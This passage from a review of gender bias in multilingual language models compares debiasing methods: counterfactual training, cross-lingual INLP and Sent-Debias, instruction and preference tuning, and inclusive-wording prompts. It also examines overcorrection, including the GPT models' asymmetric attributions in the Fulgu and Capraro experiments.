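| Mostly female | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.68 | −0.14 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mostly male | −0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The gap between women and men fell from 0.99 to 0.08 for mostly male jobs and from 1.18 to 0.50 for mostly female jobs. A few thousand passages can therefore shift a small model's internal scores considerably. The researchers report no equivalent result for German, where their test had measured grammar instead of stereotypes.

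### Debiasing in one language and testing in another

Word lists and suitable texts are easiest to find in English, so small languages would benefit if corrections made in English also worked in them. Early results were mixed. *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* cites a study that used English data to reduce gender bias for Chinese in a multilingual BERT. Two later papers describe the results of *Investigating Bias* itself differently, one calling the transfer limited and the other promising. In 2023, Vashishtha and colleagues tested six Indian languages and found that further training on gender-swapped English alone barely helped.

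One possible reason is that a multilingual model stores the same meaning differently in each language. In *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that vectors for sentences with the same meaning formed separate clusters by language in Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. A gender direction computed from English sentences may therefore point the wrong way for Dutch ones.

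Peng and colleagues trained a second, smaller network on translated TED talks to map the languages into a shared space. It compresses each sentence vector into 128 numbers, then reconstructs from them both the original vector and the translation's vector, so translations end up close together. The researchers then applied INLP and Sent-Debias, based on English text, either to the model's own vectors or in the shared space. The scores are the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model chose stereotyped sentences and 50%.

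| Test language | No correction | INLP, own vectors | INLP, shared space | Sent-Debias, own vectors | Sent-Debias, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| French | 16.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| German | 11.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

The English correction barely helped in French and didn't help at all in German or Dutch when applied to the model's own vectors. In the shared space, the scores fell in every language. The most effective source language was often not the one being tested, and it wasn't always English.

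The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Each test set has only 40 sentence pairs, so a model choosing at random would typically be about 6 points away from an even split, and several of the lowest scores are close to this. Compressing a vector to 128 numbers may also discard much of its information about the sentence. The main comparison doesn't include a run that only compresses the vectors, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from compression. The scores are also averages over gender, religion and race. Because they are based on probabilities, they don't show whether the model's German stories changed.

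*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) advises caution about relying on debiasing in English to carry over to other languages. It found that a language's share of the pretraining text predicted this transfer better than how similarly the model represents sentences in that language and in English. If more text means better transfer, languages such as Basque and Finnish, which have the fewest resources for their own debiasing, would also benefit least from debiasing in English.

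### Instruction tuning and preference training

Chat models go through further training before release, and their developers often use it to discourage offensive answers. Rowe and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning in 30 European languages and found that tuning didn't consistently lower the stereotype rate. Some tuned models were more stereotyped than the versions they were built from. The comparison included EuroLLM, Salamandra, Llama 3 and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

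These are probability scores, which may describe chat models less well than base models. Results from generated text differ somewhat. Instruction-tuned versions of OLMo wrote about women more often than the base model did. The eight instruction-tuned models in the German tests shared no male default, but all tended to follow stereotypes. Instruction tuning may therefore affect how often women appear more than it affects the roles they have.

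Preference training, a related method, teaches a model to produce the kind of answer that people or another program prefer when they compare several answers to the same request. Aya Expanse was trained this way in many languages, but Rowe and colleagues found that it tended to have higher stereotype rates than Qwen and Llama. Preference training in many languages therefore doesn't guarantee a low score. The result doesn't show that such training increases bias, because Aya also handles more European languages well, and more capable models usually score higher on this test. A fair test would compare the same model before and after preference training, using stories it writes in each language.

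### Prompts for inclusive wording

Prompt instructions take the least work of any remedy and are the easiest to undo. In the German experiment by Schmidt and Hess, an instruction to avoid masculine generics more than tripled the share of neutral or inclusive answers from Mistral 7B. Unlike most results for projection, this improvement is in generated text.

The method addresses wording, however, and a neutrally worded text can still be stereotyped. A story might call someone a *Pflegekraft* ("nursing staff member") and then describe only her warmth and good looks. Schmidt and Hess did not measure such descriptions. The method also needs a model that follows instructions, which rules out base models such as FinGPT. Such an instruction would change little in Finnish anyway.

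### Overcorrection

Debiasing can also overcorrect. Peng and colleagues note that it can make a model more biased if the model's score is already close to neutral, as happened in their own experiments. In Bartl and colleagues' test of BERT, words for men were ahead by 0.40 in balanced jobs before the further training, and words for women were ahead by 0.13 afterward. The researchers suspect that the swapped text contained slightly more words and names for women.

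Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, report a larger asymmetry in three commercial models, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. They showed the models English sentences that a child might write, such as one about a doll or a Superman figure, and asked for a possible writer's name, age and gender. Maier (2026), in *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down*, summarizes the results with an index that is 0 if every answer follows the stereotype and 1 if every answer contradicts it.

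| Model | Feminine sentences | Masculine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The models almost always attributed stereotypically feminine sentences, such as those about dolls, to girls, but they often attributed stereotypically masculine sentences to girls too. GPT-3.5 attributed a misspelled sentence about playing football to a girl in all ten attempts. Fulgu and Capraro suggest that this is because efforts to bring women into traditionally male roles have advanced further than efforts to bring men into traditionally female ones.

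Maier attributes the asymmetry to later training for inclusiveness. This is plausible, especially since GPT-3.5 sometimes mentioned diversity when asked to explain an answer. But the experiment can't confirm it without a version of the same model from before that training. A general preference for female characters would produce the same pattern, because it agrees with the feminine stereotypes and contradicts the masculine ones. The asymmetry was smaller in the newer models.

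Fulgu and Capraro also gave GPT-4 moral dilemmas. On a scale from 1 to 7, it rated harassing a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse at 3.3 on average, but rated harassing a woman for the same purpose at 1 every time. The average ratings for torturing a man and torturing a woman were much closer, at 4.7 and 4.3. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rank the moral violations directly, the gender difference disappeared.
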